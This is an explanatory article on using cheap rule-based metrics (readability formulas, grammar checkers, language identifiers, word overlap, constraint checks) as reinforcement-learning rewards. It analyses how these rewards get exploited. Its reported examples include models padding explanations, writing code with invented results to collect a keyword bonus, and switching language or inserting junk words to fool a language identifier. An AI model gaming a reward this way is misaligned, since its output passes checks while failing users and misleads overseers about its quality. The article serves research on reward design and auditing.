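# Cheap rule-based metrics as reward signals and the exploits they invite

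## What rule-based metrics measure and how they become rewards

A rule-based metric is a fixed program that scores a text by surface features such as sentence length, the number of known grammar errors, the language its letters suggest, or the number of words that match a reference text. Most of these programs are older than today's large language models. Editors used readability formulas to check manuals, and researchers used word-overlap scores to compare translation systems. Developers now also use these metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

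A rule-based metric takes almost no compute and always gives the same text the same score, but it measures only a narrow part of what makes a text good. For example, a model can raise its readability score by explaining things more plainly or by writing just four one-word sentences, and the usual formula scores the one-word sentences higher.

### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In each training step, the policy receives a prompt and writes several answers. It picks each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so the answers differ. A scorer gives each answer a reward, and the training procedure raises the probability of answers with higher rewards and lowers the probability of those with lower rewards.

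A common recipe for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to do mathematics. The team sampled 64 answers to each question and turned each answer's reward into what the field calls an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards in the group spread around their average. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that an answer's advantage then depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt, so practitioners often sample many more answers per prompt than with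 other methods.

In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards came from a learned reward model, a neural network that had itself gone through training to score solutions. The arithmetic works the same way with any source of numbers, and a readability formula will do. Suppose the prompt asks why the sea is salty, the policy writes four answers, and a readability reward gives them these (invented) scores:

| Answer | Score | Score minus average (0.5) | Advantage |
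|---|---|---|---|
| A full explanation in short sentences | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| An accurate paragraph with some technical words | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| One long, accurate sentence | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |
| A few one-word fragments | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |

The standard deviation here is about 0.255. The step makes every token of the fragment answer more likely and the tokens of the paragraph and the long sentence less likely. It gets no signal from the first answer, the one most people would want. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability past a set limit in one step, so a single prompt changes little, but the effect builds up over thousands of prompts.

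If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the metric provides no training signal. When the scores do differ, the calculation removes the overall scale of the differences. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, almost as strong a push as in the table, although the answers hardly differ. A trivial surface difference can therefore affect training about as strongly as a large one if nothing else separates the answers.

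Most versions of GRPO also include a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. If the policy gives a token probability p and the reference model gives it q, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty as q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, which is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model gave the full stop after "Sea" a probability of 0.1 and training has raised it to 0.5. The penalty is 0.81, or about 0.03 after multiplying by the paper's coefficient of 0.04. This is small compared with an advantage of 1.57, so at this setting the penalty slows the drift towards fragments but won't stop it if the reward strongly and consistently favours them.

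The model that the penalty keeps the policy close to also varies. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed reference model. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative variant that resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. The experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) train from scratch and have no earlier model to use as a reference, so the penalty ties the policy to the snapshot that generated the latest answers. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward arrived only at the end of a task, and the error rose over training. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the penalty "for simplicity and memory saving". Two experiments that both report using GRPO can thus differ a good deal in how freely the policy could change.

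### What each tool computes

**Readability.** The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, or FKGL, estimates the US school grade a reader needs in order to follow a text. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, worked it out for the US Navy, whose training manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. They took 18 passages from the manuals, blanked out every fifth word, and had 531 enlisted personnel fill the gaps. A passage counted as ninth-grade material, for example, if half the people reading at ninth-grade level got at least 35% of the gaps right. A regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others, then gave the formula:

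FKGL = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The sentence "Rivers dissolve salt from the rocks they cross and carry it to the sea, where it stays when the water evaporates" has 21 words and 28 syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 8.3. The grade falls to 2.9 when the same number of words and syllables is split into three sentences: "Rivers dissolve salt from the rocks they cross. They carry it to the sea. It stays there when the water evaporates." Most readers would probably find this version easier, though not by five and a half school years, so the formula does measure something real. But "Sea. Salt. Rain. Rock." scores −3.4, the lowest grade possible, because the score doesn't depend on word order, truth or relevance to the question. Kincaid and colleagues had already noticed that a writer can "simply cut sentences in two" when a formula includes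 sentence length, but they kept it in because it improved their predictions.

A classic grammar checker works from a list of mistakes. LanguageTool, a free open-source checker, splits a text into sentences and words, labels each word with its part of speech, and looks for matches with stored error patterns. For example, it suggests "bad" when "bed" or "bat" comes directly before "English" or "attitude". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that LanguageTool ships with thousands of hand-written rules for English, along with some statistics for unusual word sequences and commonly confused words. LanguageTool's *Development Overview* explains that the rules describe errors, not correct sentences.

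When a rule-based checker's error count is used as a reward, any text that matches no error pattern gets full marks, and shorter texts have fewer chances to match one. Dividing errors by word count reduces the advantage of short texts but doesn't test whether the text makes sense. In *A Systematic Review of Automated Grammar Checking in English Language*, Soni and Thakur (2018) treat semantic errors as a separate category, in which the grammar is intact but the meaning is wrong, as in "I am going to the library to buy a book."

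A length reward depends only on the number of tokens in a response. It falls as the count rises or as the count moves away from a target. Developers use such rewards to make models less wordy or to keep them to a length the user asked for. If the target is 200 tokens, a careful argument and a passage of filler get the same reward when both are 200 tokens long.

**Language.** A language identifier predicts which language a text is in. Developers use one to give a language-consistency reward, a bonus for reasoning or answering in the language the user wants. One such identifier, fastText, breaks a text into short runs of characters and feeds them to a very small neural network. Its *Language identification* page offers two versions that cover 176 languages, one of 126 megabytes and a compressed one of 917 kilobytes.

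Lingua, a similar tool for 75 languages, applies rules first. It determines the alphabet and looks for characters that occur in only one or a few languages, which is sometimes enough to identify the language. If not, it compares the frequencies of sequences of one to five characters with those it has stored for each remaining language. In its developer's tests on German, it recognised 74.2% of single words, 93.9% of word pairs and 99.7% of full sentences, so a reward built on it will be much noisier for one-word answers than for paragraphs. Neither tool checks whether the text is good German or answers the question.

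Strictly speaking, these two are not rule systems at all. Their developers fitted them to data: fastText to Wikipedia, to the example sentences of the Tatoeba project and to a collection of news from south-eastern Europe, and Lingua to news sites, with a million sentences in each training collection. It still makes sense to group them with the rules. They are small and they stay frozen while the policy trains. Above all, the labels they learned from record which language a text is in, and nobody's opinion of how good it is. (The weights in FKGL came out of data too, from comprehension tests, so contact with data can't be what divides a rule-based metric from a learned reward model. The division is whether the data were judgements of quality.)

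BLEU, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, both measure a text's **word overlap** with a human-written reference. In its simplest form, ROUGE measures the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's text. BLEU measures the share of the model's words and phrases, up to four words long, that appear in the reference, and it lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference.

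If the reference is "the boat left the harbour at dawn", the sentence "the boat did not leave the harbour at dawn" contradicts it but contains six of its seven words, for a simple ROUGE score of 0.86. "The ship sailed at first light" is a fair paraphrase but contains only two of the words and scores 0.29. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, call similarity to a reference a proxy for quality. They note that the same information often has many equally good wordings, so a fair comparison may need several references, each of which someone has to write and check. The other tools described here need no reference.

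**Explicit instructions.** A constraint checker tests whether a response obeys an instruction that a program can verify. The best-known set of these instructions is in IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers published in 2023. It includes a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a given number of times, a ban on commas, and an answer in a particular data format. A few lines of code check each instruction by counting words, searching for a string or trying to parse the output. This is about as reliable as scoring gets for the instruction itself, but it leaves the rest of the request unscored. If a user asks for a poem that includes the word "lantern" three times, a response that consists only of "lantern lantern lantern" passes the keyword check.

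### Reward hacking and degenerate text

That last output is an accepted error, meaning that the metric passes it although it fails the user's task. Every metric above accepts some errors, and a model may produce one by accident. Reward hacking occurs when training leads the model to produce them regularly, raising the reward while the intended quality stays the same or gets worse.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, which is somewhat stricter. They define hacking as occurring when optimising an imperfect proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that the proxy must have been a reasonable choice. Training a model on the exact negative of the true reward would make quality collapse, but it would be odd to call that hacking.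 The paper also requires a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred, since a model can fall slightly short of the best possible result without hacking.

The rule-based metrics mostly meet the first of these requirements, since people adopted them because good text tends to score well on them. The threshold is harder to establish because nobody has a true score for "a good explanation of why the sea is salty". Experimenters therefore need a second measure, such as human readers or another language model that grades the answers, and a finding of reward hacking is only as reliable as that measure.

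Degenerate text, the extreme case, scores well but is broken or empty. It may consist of fragments, repetition, filler or a bare list of required words. "Sea. Salt. Rain. Rock." is degenerate under a readability reward. The three-sentence version about rivers still explains why the sea is salty, so it is not degenerate, even though most of its improvement came from two full stops. Much hacked text lies between these two examples. An answer that has dropped its caveats to get shorter still reads well, and a reader who never saw the longer version would not notice the loss.

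### Main reward, small addition or guardrail

How much a metric can be exploited depends partly on its role in the total reward. The same language identifier can have any of three roles.

A rule-based metric can be the main reward, so that the policy gains only by scoring higher on it. Constraint checkers often work this way in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each output and returns the reward. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the RLVR reward as a fixed amount if the output is correct and zero otherwise, minus the KL penalty. For a mathematics problem, "correct" means that the final answer matches the known one. For the instruction "use no commas", it means only that the text has no commas, so the program scores nothing beyond that surface feature.

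A metric can instead add a small bonus to a correctness reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and using the right language adds 0.1. The policy can earn at most 0.1 from language alone. But GRPO compares answers only within a group of answers to the same question. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, the language bonus alone determines what the policy learns from that question.

Finally, a rule-based metric can serve as a guardrail, a pass-or-fail check that removes the reward when a known kind of bad output appears. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, used one to train a model to reason in the user's language. If a language detector finds any other language in the reasoning or the answer, or if the output breaks the required format, the reward is −1. Otherwise a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets between 1 and 2, depending on how well its reasoning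 matches an English solution. A correct answer in the wrong language therefore ranks below a wrong answer in the right one, the reverse of their order under the small bonus. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because they considered the bonuses added in earlier work too weak a constraint.

Unlike a graded score, a guardrail also offers no further reward once an output passes. A readability reward with no lower limit keeps favouring shorter sentences down to a grade of −3.4, whereas a check that the grade is below 8 treats 7.9 and −3.4 alike. One condition under which hacking grows is that the metric keeps scoring outputs differently after the useful improvement is over.

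### The claimed advantages

Rule-based metrics leave out a lot, but Pan and colleagues collect the usual arguments for using them in a comparison of reward types. They rate rule-based rewards low on annotation cost and high on interpretability, because the rules are explicit and open to audit, and such rewards need no retraining as the policy improves. They also rate the risk of reward hacking as low, but that rating deserves some caution. Their examples are answer checks for mathematics and code and simple format checks, and a program that compares a number with the known solution is a much tighter test than one that counts syllables.

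Lingua's developer reports that it can classify 225,000 short texts in about 21 seconds on a desktop computer, or some 10,000 a second. A learned reward model, by contrast, has to run a neural network, often one with billions of parameters, over every answer, and someone must first collect the preferences to train it on.

Rule-based metrics are repeatable, meaning that the same text always gets the same score. A language model used as a judge may score the same text differently between runs or when the prompt is reworded. If two teams use the same version of a rule-based metric, one can rerun the other's experiment and know that the reward hasn't changed.

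A metric is inspectable if people can see why a text got its score. A grammar checker with hand-written rules can show which rule fired. Soni and Thakur count this as a strength, along with the ease of adding, changing or removing a single rule, but they note that maintaining hundreds of rules by hand is tedious. Formulas and pattern lists are the easiest to inspect. fastText is harder because its file holds fitted numbers that nobody can read as rules, although anyone can still probe it with test sentences.

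Finally, advocates say that these metrics don't drift. A frozen program applies the same standard throughout training, whereas a learned reward model that scored the early outputs well may misjudge the unfamiliar ones that a changed policy produces later. *DeepSeekMath* tried to remedy this by continually retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs, mixed with 10% of the older data. A readability formula doesn't need retraining, but it also can't adjust when the policy finds a new exploit. The score for one-word sentences stays at −3.4 however many of them the policy writes.

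## When raising a score lowers the quality it stood for

Training on a rule-based metric is safe if no change that raises the score can lower the quality behind it. Skalse and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some policy has a higher average proxy reward than another policy but a lower average true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

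Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much.

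The robot chooses from eight fixed plans, but a language model samples its outputs from probabilities that training can set to almost any values. For policies of this kind, Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

Raising the average score can lower the average quality even when the metric ranks individual answers correctly. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 1, 0.8 and 0, and a metric scores them 1, 0.3 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average quality of 0.8 and an average score of 0.3. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time averages 0.5 on both, so switching to it raises the score but lowers the quality.

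By this standard almost every rule-based metric is hackable, so the definition doesn't help much in identifying the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict and note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The threshold in *Correlated Proxies* is more practical. It requires that the policy that maximises the proxy earn less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. For a readability reward, with the untrained model as the reference, the threshold is met if the fully trained model explains things worse than the untrained one did.

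### How accepted errors spread

Neither definition describes how a policy gets from good answers to bad ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked this out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed checker that passes or fails each output. They divide outputs into correct answers, which all pass, accepted errors, and rejected errors. They then describe the policy by its acceptance probability, p, which is the chance that an output passes, and its hacked share, q, which is the proportion of passing outputs that are accepted errors.

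The probability of a correct output is therefore p(1 − q), and that of an accepted error is pq. The average reward is simply p, whatever the value of q. Suppose training changes the policy like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, p | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Hacked share, q | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Correct outputs, p(1 − q) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Accepted errors, pq | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The reward has gone up by half, and the model gives fewer correct answers than before. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls at any moment when

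p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The right-hand side is the correctness gained because more outputs pass, and the left-hand side is the correctness lost because more of the passing outputs are wrong. In the example, the pass rate p averages 0.5 and the hacked share q averages 0.425. The gain is (1 − 0.425) × 0.20 = 0.115 and the loss is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, which leaves a net loss of 0.06. A rising hacked share doesn't always lower correctness. If q had stopped at 0.50, the share of correct outputs would have stayed at 0.30.

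Whether q rises depends on how the outputs share the model's parameters, since a change that makes one output more likely also affects others. For each group of outputs, Moya and colleagues take the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. If s_G, s_H and s_N are these directions for correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, the log of the odds of an accepted error against a correct output changes at the rate

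p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

The hacked share grows when the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it increases with q because training pushes towards accepted errors in proportion to their share of what passes.

They call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. A readability check probably has this property. If the check passes any text below grade 8, shortening sentences and words can turn a rejected answer into a good one, but shortening them further turns the good answer into fragments that still pass. A policy that learns to write shorter sentences makes both changes more likely.

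In the simplest case, each group has one output, and each output has its own adjustable weight. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so accepted errors gain on correct outputs only if they already make up more than half of what passes. The policy in the table starts with q at 0.25, so its accepted errors could not have gained on correct outputs in this case. A flaw that starts in a minority of passing outputs can gain only if leakage is less negative, which depends on how the model represents the outputs.

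Moya and colleagues tested this in simulations that started with two-thirds of outputs passing. When 10% of those passing outputs were incorrect, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. In the 30% case, changing only the rejected outputs' features so that leakage became strongly negative prevented the fall.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. The reward depended only on the last pair, and each prompt contained a hint with the last pair right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the test answers passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. The team had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included copied hints, and they used no KL penalty. The run therefore shows how far an existing flaw can spread, but gives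 little evidence of how often a model would find one on its own.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues proved that training logs alone can't guarantee that a developer will notice the problem, even if they contain every prompt, output, reward and parameter update. Suppose every output that passes the checker is correct in one world, but some are wrong in another. The checker is the same in both worlds and gives the same rewards, so training makes the same updates and produces the same logs. Any alarm based on those logs that goes off in the second world would also go off, falsely, in the first.

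Even a developer who knows that some accepted outputs are errors cannot reliably identify them from the record alone. No adjustment based on the record is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs. If the two groups swapped labels, the record would look the same, and an adjustment that had reduced errors would reduce correct outputs instead.

These proofs assume that the developer knows nothing else about the task. Anyone who reads the outputs in the logs can see that "Sea. Salt. Rain. Rock." explains nothing, but they are using their knowledge of what an explanation is, which isn't part of the readability formula.

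A KL penalty doesn't supply this knowledge either. It limits how far the policy moves, whether towards correct outputs or towards errors. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of an accepted error can differ from its value under the reference model by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training starts from the reference model, K can't exceed (1 − starting acceptance)/β, where β is the penalty's coefficient. With a starting acceptance of 0.40 and the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, K could reach 15. The limit on the change in probability would then be above 1, so it would have no effect. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales its rewards. Guaranteeing a change of no more than 0.1 would take a coefficient of 30, which would also prevent acceptance from rising by more than 0.1.

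Audits do add the missing information, because a person or a more reliable program examines an output that passed and records whether it is correct. Moya and colleagues add a second push to each update, away from the errors that audits find. On its own, this push can also make correct outputs less likely, as it did at first in one of their simulations. They therefore remove the part of the push that would change the total acceptance rate, so that any probability the remaining push takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

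For this to work, the push must be stronger than the drift towards errors, and the audits must cover the kinds of error the policy makes. In the digit task, 97.2% of test answers were correct when the team audited every accepted answer during training, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Those audits were exact and took no one's time because a program had the right answers. Auditing explanations of why the sea is salty would take readers' time, and the readers would sometimes disagree.

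### From pass-or-fail checks to graded scores

FKGL stays fixed during training, as the theory requires, but it gives a graded score. This makes the problem worse, because fragments earn a higher reward than a good explanation, whereas a pass/fail score would reward both equally.

Suppose a policy has only three possible outputs. It gives a clear explanation with probability 0.30, fragments with probability 0.10 and one long sentence with probability 0.60. If their scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.36. Each output's weight changes at a rate equal to its probability times the gap between its score and the average. That is 0.30 × 0.14 = 0.042 for the explanation and 0.10 × 0.54 = 0.054 for the fragments, so the fragments' weight grows faster. Under a check that passes both and fails the long sentence, the rates would be 0.18 and 0.06, and the explanation's weight would grow faster.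 With the graded score, if training uses exact updates and continues long enough, the highest-scoring output ends up with nearly all the probability, however rare it was at first.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested graded rewards on a task where a program can calculate the true quality of an answer. A model with 4 billion parameters explained why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request, and the program calculated which facts had determined the decision. One flawed reward measured whether the facts in the explanation were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, this reward was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Training on the true score instead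 raised that score to 0.871 on average.

Other flawed rewards in the same experiment gave scores that were too high or too low but ranked the explanations in nearly the right order. They did little or no harm, as expected when the training method compares answers within a group. FKGL gets the order wrong when it ranks fragments above an explanation. How much damage this does is hard to predict, though. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software and settings, the true score always ended below that of the comparison run, but the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment.

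The theory's second assumption is that the checker never rejects a correct output. Readability formulas violate it because they give low scores to some good text, such as an accurate paragraph that needs technical words. Moya and colleagues show that total correctness can then fall even as accepted errors become rarer. This happens if training removes good outputs that fail the check faster than it adds good outputs that pass. A readability reward could therefore lower quality by driving out accurate but technical answers, even without producing any broken text.

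Finally, the theory uses an exact gradient, which weights every possible output by its probability. Real training uses only sampled outputs, so it can't reward a flaw until one of them contains it. If a policy writes a certain kind of broken text once in 10,000 answers and each step samples 256, the flaw appears about once in 39 steps.

### Errors a policy can reach

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and also concluded that how often a checker is wrong matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the mistake. They distinguished random errors, which don't depend on what the output contains, from systematic errors, which follow from some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword.

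Random errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a checker passes 10% of bad outputs and fails 20% of good ones at random. A good output then earns 0.8 on average and a bad one earns 0.1, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. The signal is weaker but still in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that, without a KL penalty, training reaches the same end point as long as this difference is positive, and makes the model worse if it is negative. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. The model still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with correct rewards, but another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

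These findings give little reassurance about rule-based metrics. Such a metric always gives the same text the same score, so each of its errors comes from some feature of the text that a policy can learn to produce or avoid.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted mistakes in a checker for arithmetic problems. With an accurate checker, a small Qwen model learned to solve 85.6% of the problems. When the checker also passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model solved 64.3%. It opened with the word and then mostly reasoned properly. When the word was "python" instead, the model solved only 0.6%, because it learned to write code followed by an invented result.

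The effect of rewarding a phrase depended on the outputs it appeared in. Egashira and colleagues measured how common outputs containing each rewarded phrase were before training, and whether they were better or worse than average. Outputs containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were both slightly worse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and rewarding it produced a model that repeated the prompt many times and solved 2% of the problems. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the model trained with that reward stopped using the phrase and solved 89%. A separate model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote the rewarded word "python" during training, so it learned almost as if the reward had no flaw.

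Some flaws are also hard for a model to trigger. When the checker passed any answer within a certain length range, training usually just slowed down. The effect was worst when the range was near 300 tokens, the length that answers tended towards anyway.

Wrongly rejecting good outputs was less harmful in these experiments, but the models still changed their behaviour to avoid rejection. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese. Another model, OLMo, inserted repetitive English words that made the language identifier misclassify its answers.

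### When to expect degenerate text

Together, these results predict degenerate text under four conditions. The first is that the metric ignores content, so broken text can score as well as good text, or better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which many different outputs receive the same score. FKGL compresses text in this way because it ignores word order and truth.

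The policy must also be able to find text that exploits the flaw. It may already write such text occasionally, or a graded score may lead it there in small steps. A readability reward provides those steps because each slightly shorter sentence raises the score a little, so the policy doesn't have to begin with one-word sentences. A keyword check doesn't reward partial progress towards a bare list of keywords, so the policy has to produce one by chance, and the list then scores no higher than a proper answer containing the same words.

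Third, no other part of the reward counteracts the exploit strongly enough. To counteract it, a reward has to depend on the content that the metric misses. Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed checker with an accurate one. Using the accurate checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to repair the milder failures, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to give correct answers alongside it, so an opposing reward may preserve the content without removing an odd surface habit.

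The last condition is that training runs long enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that as training raises the proxy, the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls. The paper gives a rule for stopping before the fall, but stopping early may give up some real improvement, and the rule requires knowing a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can differ. Nobody knows that limit for a quality such as clear explanation. Failure also begins at widely varying times. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments with biased LLM judges, models began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A short run that produces good, readable text is therefore weak evidence that a longer one would.

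## How well the metrics agree with readers before any training

Developers often justify using a metric as a reward by saying that its scores agree with people's judgements of ordinary text. For word-overlap and readability metrics, researchers have found that this agreement is weak when people judge one text at a time.

### Ranking systems and ranking single summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, five for each of 500 articles. A person wrote one summary of each article, and machine systems wrote the other four. Five crowd workers rated each summary's overall quality on a three-point scale. The simplest form of ROUGE, which counts single words, had a correlation of 0.30 with the average rating, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BLEU's correlation was about the same.

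Böhm and colleagues also tested whether ROUGE could pick out the good summaries, which matters more for a reward. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it ranked in the top two of the five for its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE picked as good met this standard. Random guessing could have been right up to 40% of the time, since at most two of the five summaries could qualify, barring ties.

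ROUGE is much better at ranking whole systems than single summaries, because averaging over many documents cancels out much of the error in single scores. Suppose one system's summaries are better than another's by 0.1 on average, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. When one summary from each system is compared, the better system scores higher only 56% of the time. When averages over 500 documents are compared, it scores higher more than 99.9% of the time if the errors are independent.

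This averaging doesn't help reinforcement learning select which answer to reinforce. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, and ROUGE is bad at that comparison. A metric's success at ranking systems is therefore poor evidence that it will work as a reward.

### Readability formulas and readers

Readability formulas agree with readers even less. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, calculated eight formulas, including FKGL, and 1,066 other text features for two sets of simplified English texts. Fifteen crowd workers rated each of the 600 sentences in one set, and three judges rated each of the 500 paragraphs in the other.

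No feature correlated above 0.22 with perceived simplicity for sentences, or above 0.30 for paragraphs. None of the eight formulas was among the ten best predictors of simplicity in either set. For sentences, the features correlated most strongly with ratings of how well the simplification preserved the meaning. Raters gave lower meaning scores to simplifications that had removed more words, with a correlation of about −0.4. FKGL can't measure that loss because it is calculated from the simplified text alone.

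These ratings are opinions about simplicity, and a text that looks simple may still be hard to follow. Reading Rockets' *Can Readability Formulas Be Used to Successfully Gauge Difficulty of Reading Materials?* describes a North Carolina State University study that measured reading performance instead. The researchers had 360 pupils in grades 2 to 5 read six passages aloud, compared their fluency with the levels that eight formulas assigned, and found that the formulas were usually inaccurate.

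FKGL is partly right to favor splitting long sentences, which can help readers. In *The Fewer Splits are Better*, Nomoto (2023) had seven people judge each of 221 complex sentences alongside a two-sentence and a three-sentence version. About two-thirds found the two-sentence version easier than the original, and just over 60% preferred the three-sentence version to the original. When they compared the two split versions, however, 58% chose two sentences and 40% chose three.

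FKGL has no such turning point. If the word and syllable counts stayed the same, the example about rivers and salt would have a grade of 4.2 as two sentences, and the three-sentence version scores even lower. A policy trained on FKGL would keep splitting sentences after most of Nomoto's readers would have stopped.

Nomoto also built a statistical model of which split version people chose and concluded that FKGL strongly influenced their choices. The evidence for this is modest. Removing FKGL from a model with six predictors lowered its predictive score by 1.7 points, with a standard error of 2.4, whereas removing the readers' own fluency ratings lowered it by 64 points. The participants were native English speakers with degrees, and people who read less easily might prefer shorter sentences.

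Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, showed that trivial edits can lower a text's FKGL grade without making it easier to read. They took the output of five simplification systems and inserted a full stop at a random point in each sentence. For one system, Dress-Ls, the average grade fell from 5.02 to 1.42. When they also replaced the longest word in every sentence with "the", it fell to 0.16.

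Adding the random full stops lowered other automatic scores only slightly. BLEU fell from 0.237 to 0.195, and SARI, a simplification score that compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with human examples, fell from 0.363 to 0.361. Changing a tenth of the sentences was enough to give Dress-Ls the best FKGL score of the five systems, and it kept its lead on BLEU and SARI.

Tanprasert and Kauchak collected no human ratings, but a full stop in a random place is unlikely to help a reader. They point out that FKGL's developers fitted it to passages by human writers, who mostly put full stops in sensible places. Full stops in machine output may not be in sensible places.

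### Errors that a grammar checker misses

The main weakness of grammar checkers is recall, the share of real errors they find. Rule-based checkers tend to have low recall because they catch only errors that someone has written a rule for. Soni and Thakur found that developers test their checkers on different data and different kinds of error, and that most of the tools aren't available to others, so there is no single recall figure to quote.

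Two examples show which errors a rule-based grammar checker is likely to miss. "After a hour" is easy to catch because a rule only has to look at two neighbouring words. "A fair little girl under a tree" is harder. It has no verb, but each word fits the words beside it, so the checker has to analyse the structure of the whole sentence to find the problem. Fragments like this are also a common form of degenerate text, so a checker with low recall may miss the kind of output that training on its error count could produce.

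### People writing to a formula

Publishers were asking writers to meet target readability scores long before anyone trained a language model on them. Davison (1981), in *Readability*, warned that formulas meant for evaluating a text almost inevitably influence how writers change it to match a certain reading level.

A year later, Davison and Kantor (1982) compared four texts for adults with versions that editors had adapted for less skilled readers. Some changes, such as splitting complex sentences or replacing words, looked like attempts to satisfy a readability formula. These were not always the most successful changes, and some made the text harder to understand. For example, "The road flooded because the drain was blocked" might become "The drain was blocked. The road flooded." The sentences are shorter, but readers have to infer that the blocked drain caused the flood. The adaptations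 worked best when the editor wrote conscientiously, with attention to the order of ideas and to what readers already knew.

Armbruster, Osborn and Davison (1985) listed influences on comprehension that readability formulas ignore, including the difficulty of the content, the organisation of ideas and the page layout. An editor who works only on what the formulas count has no reason to improve any of these.

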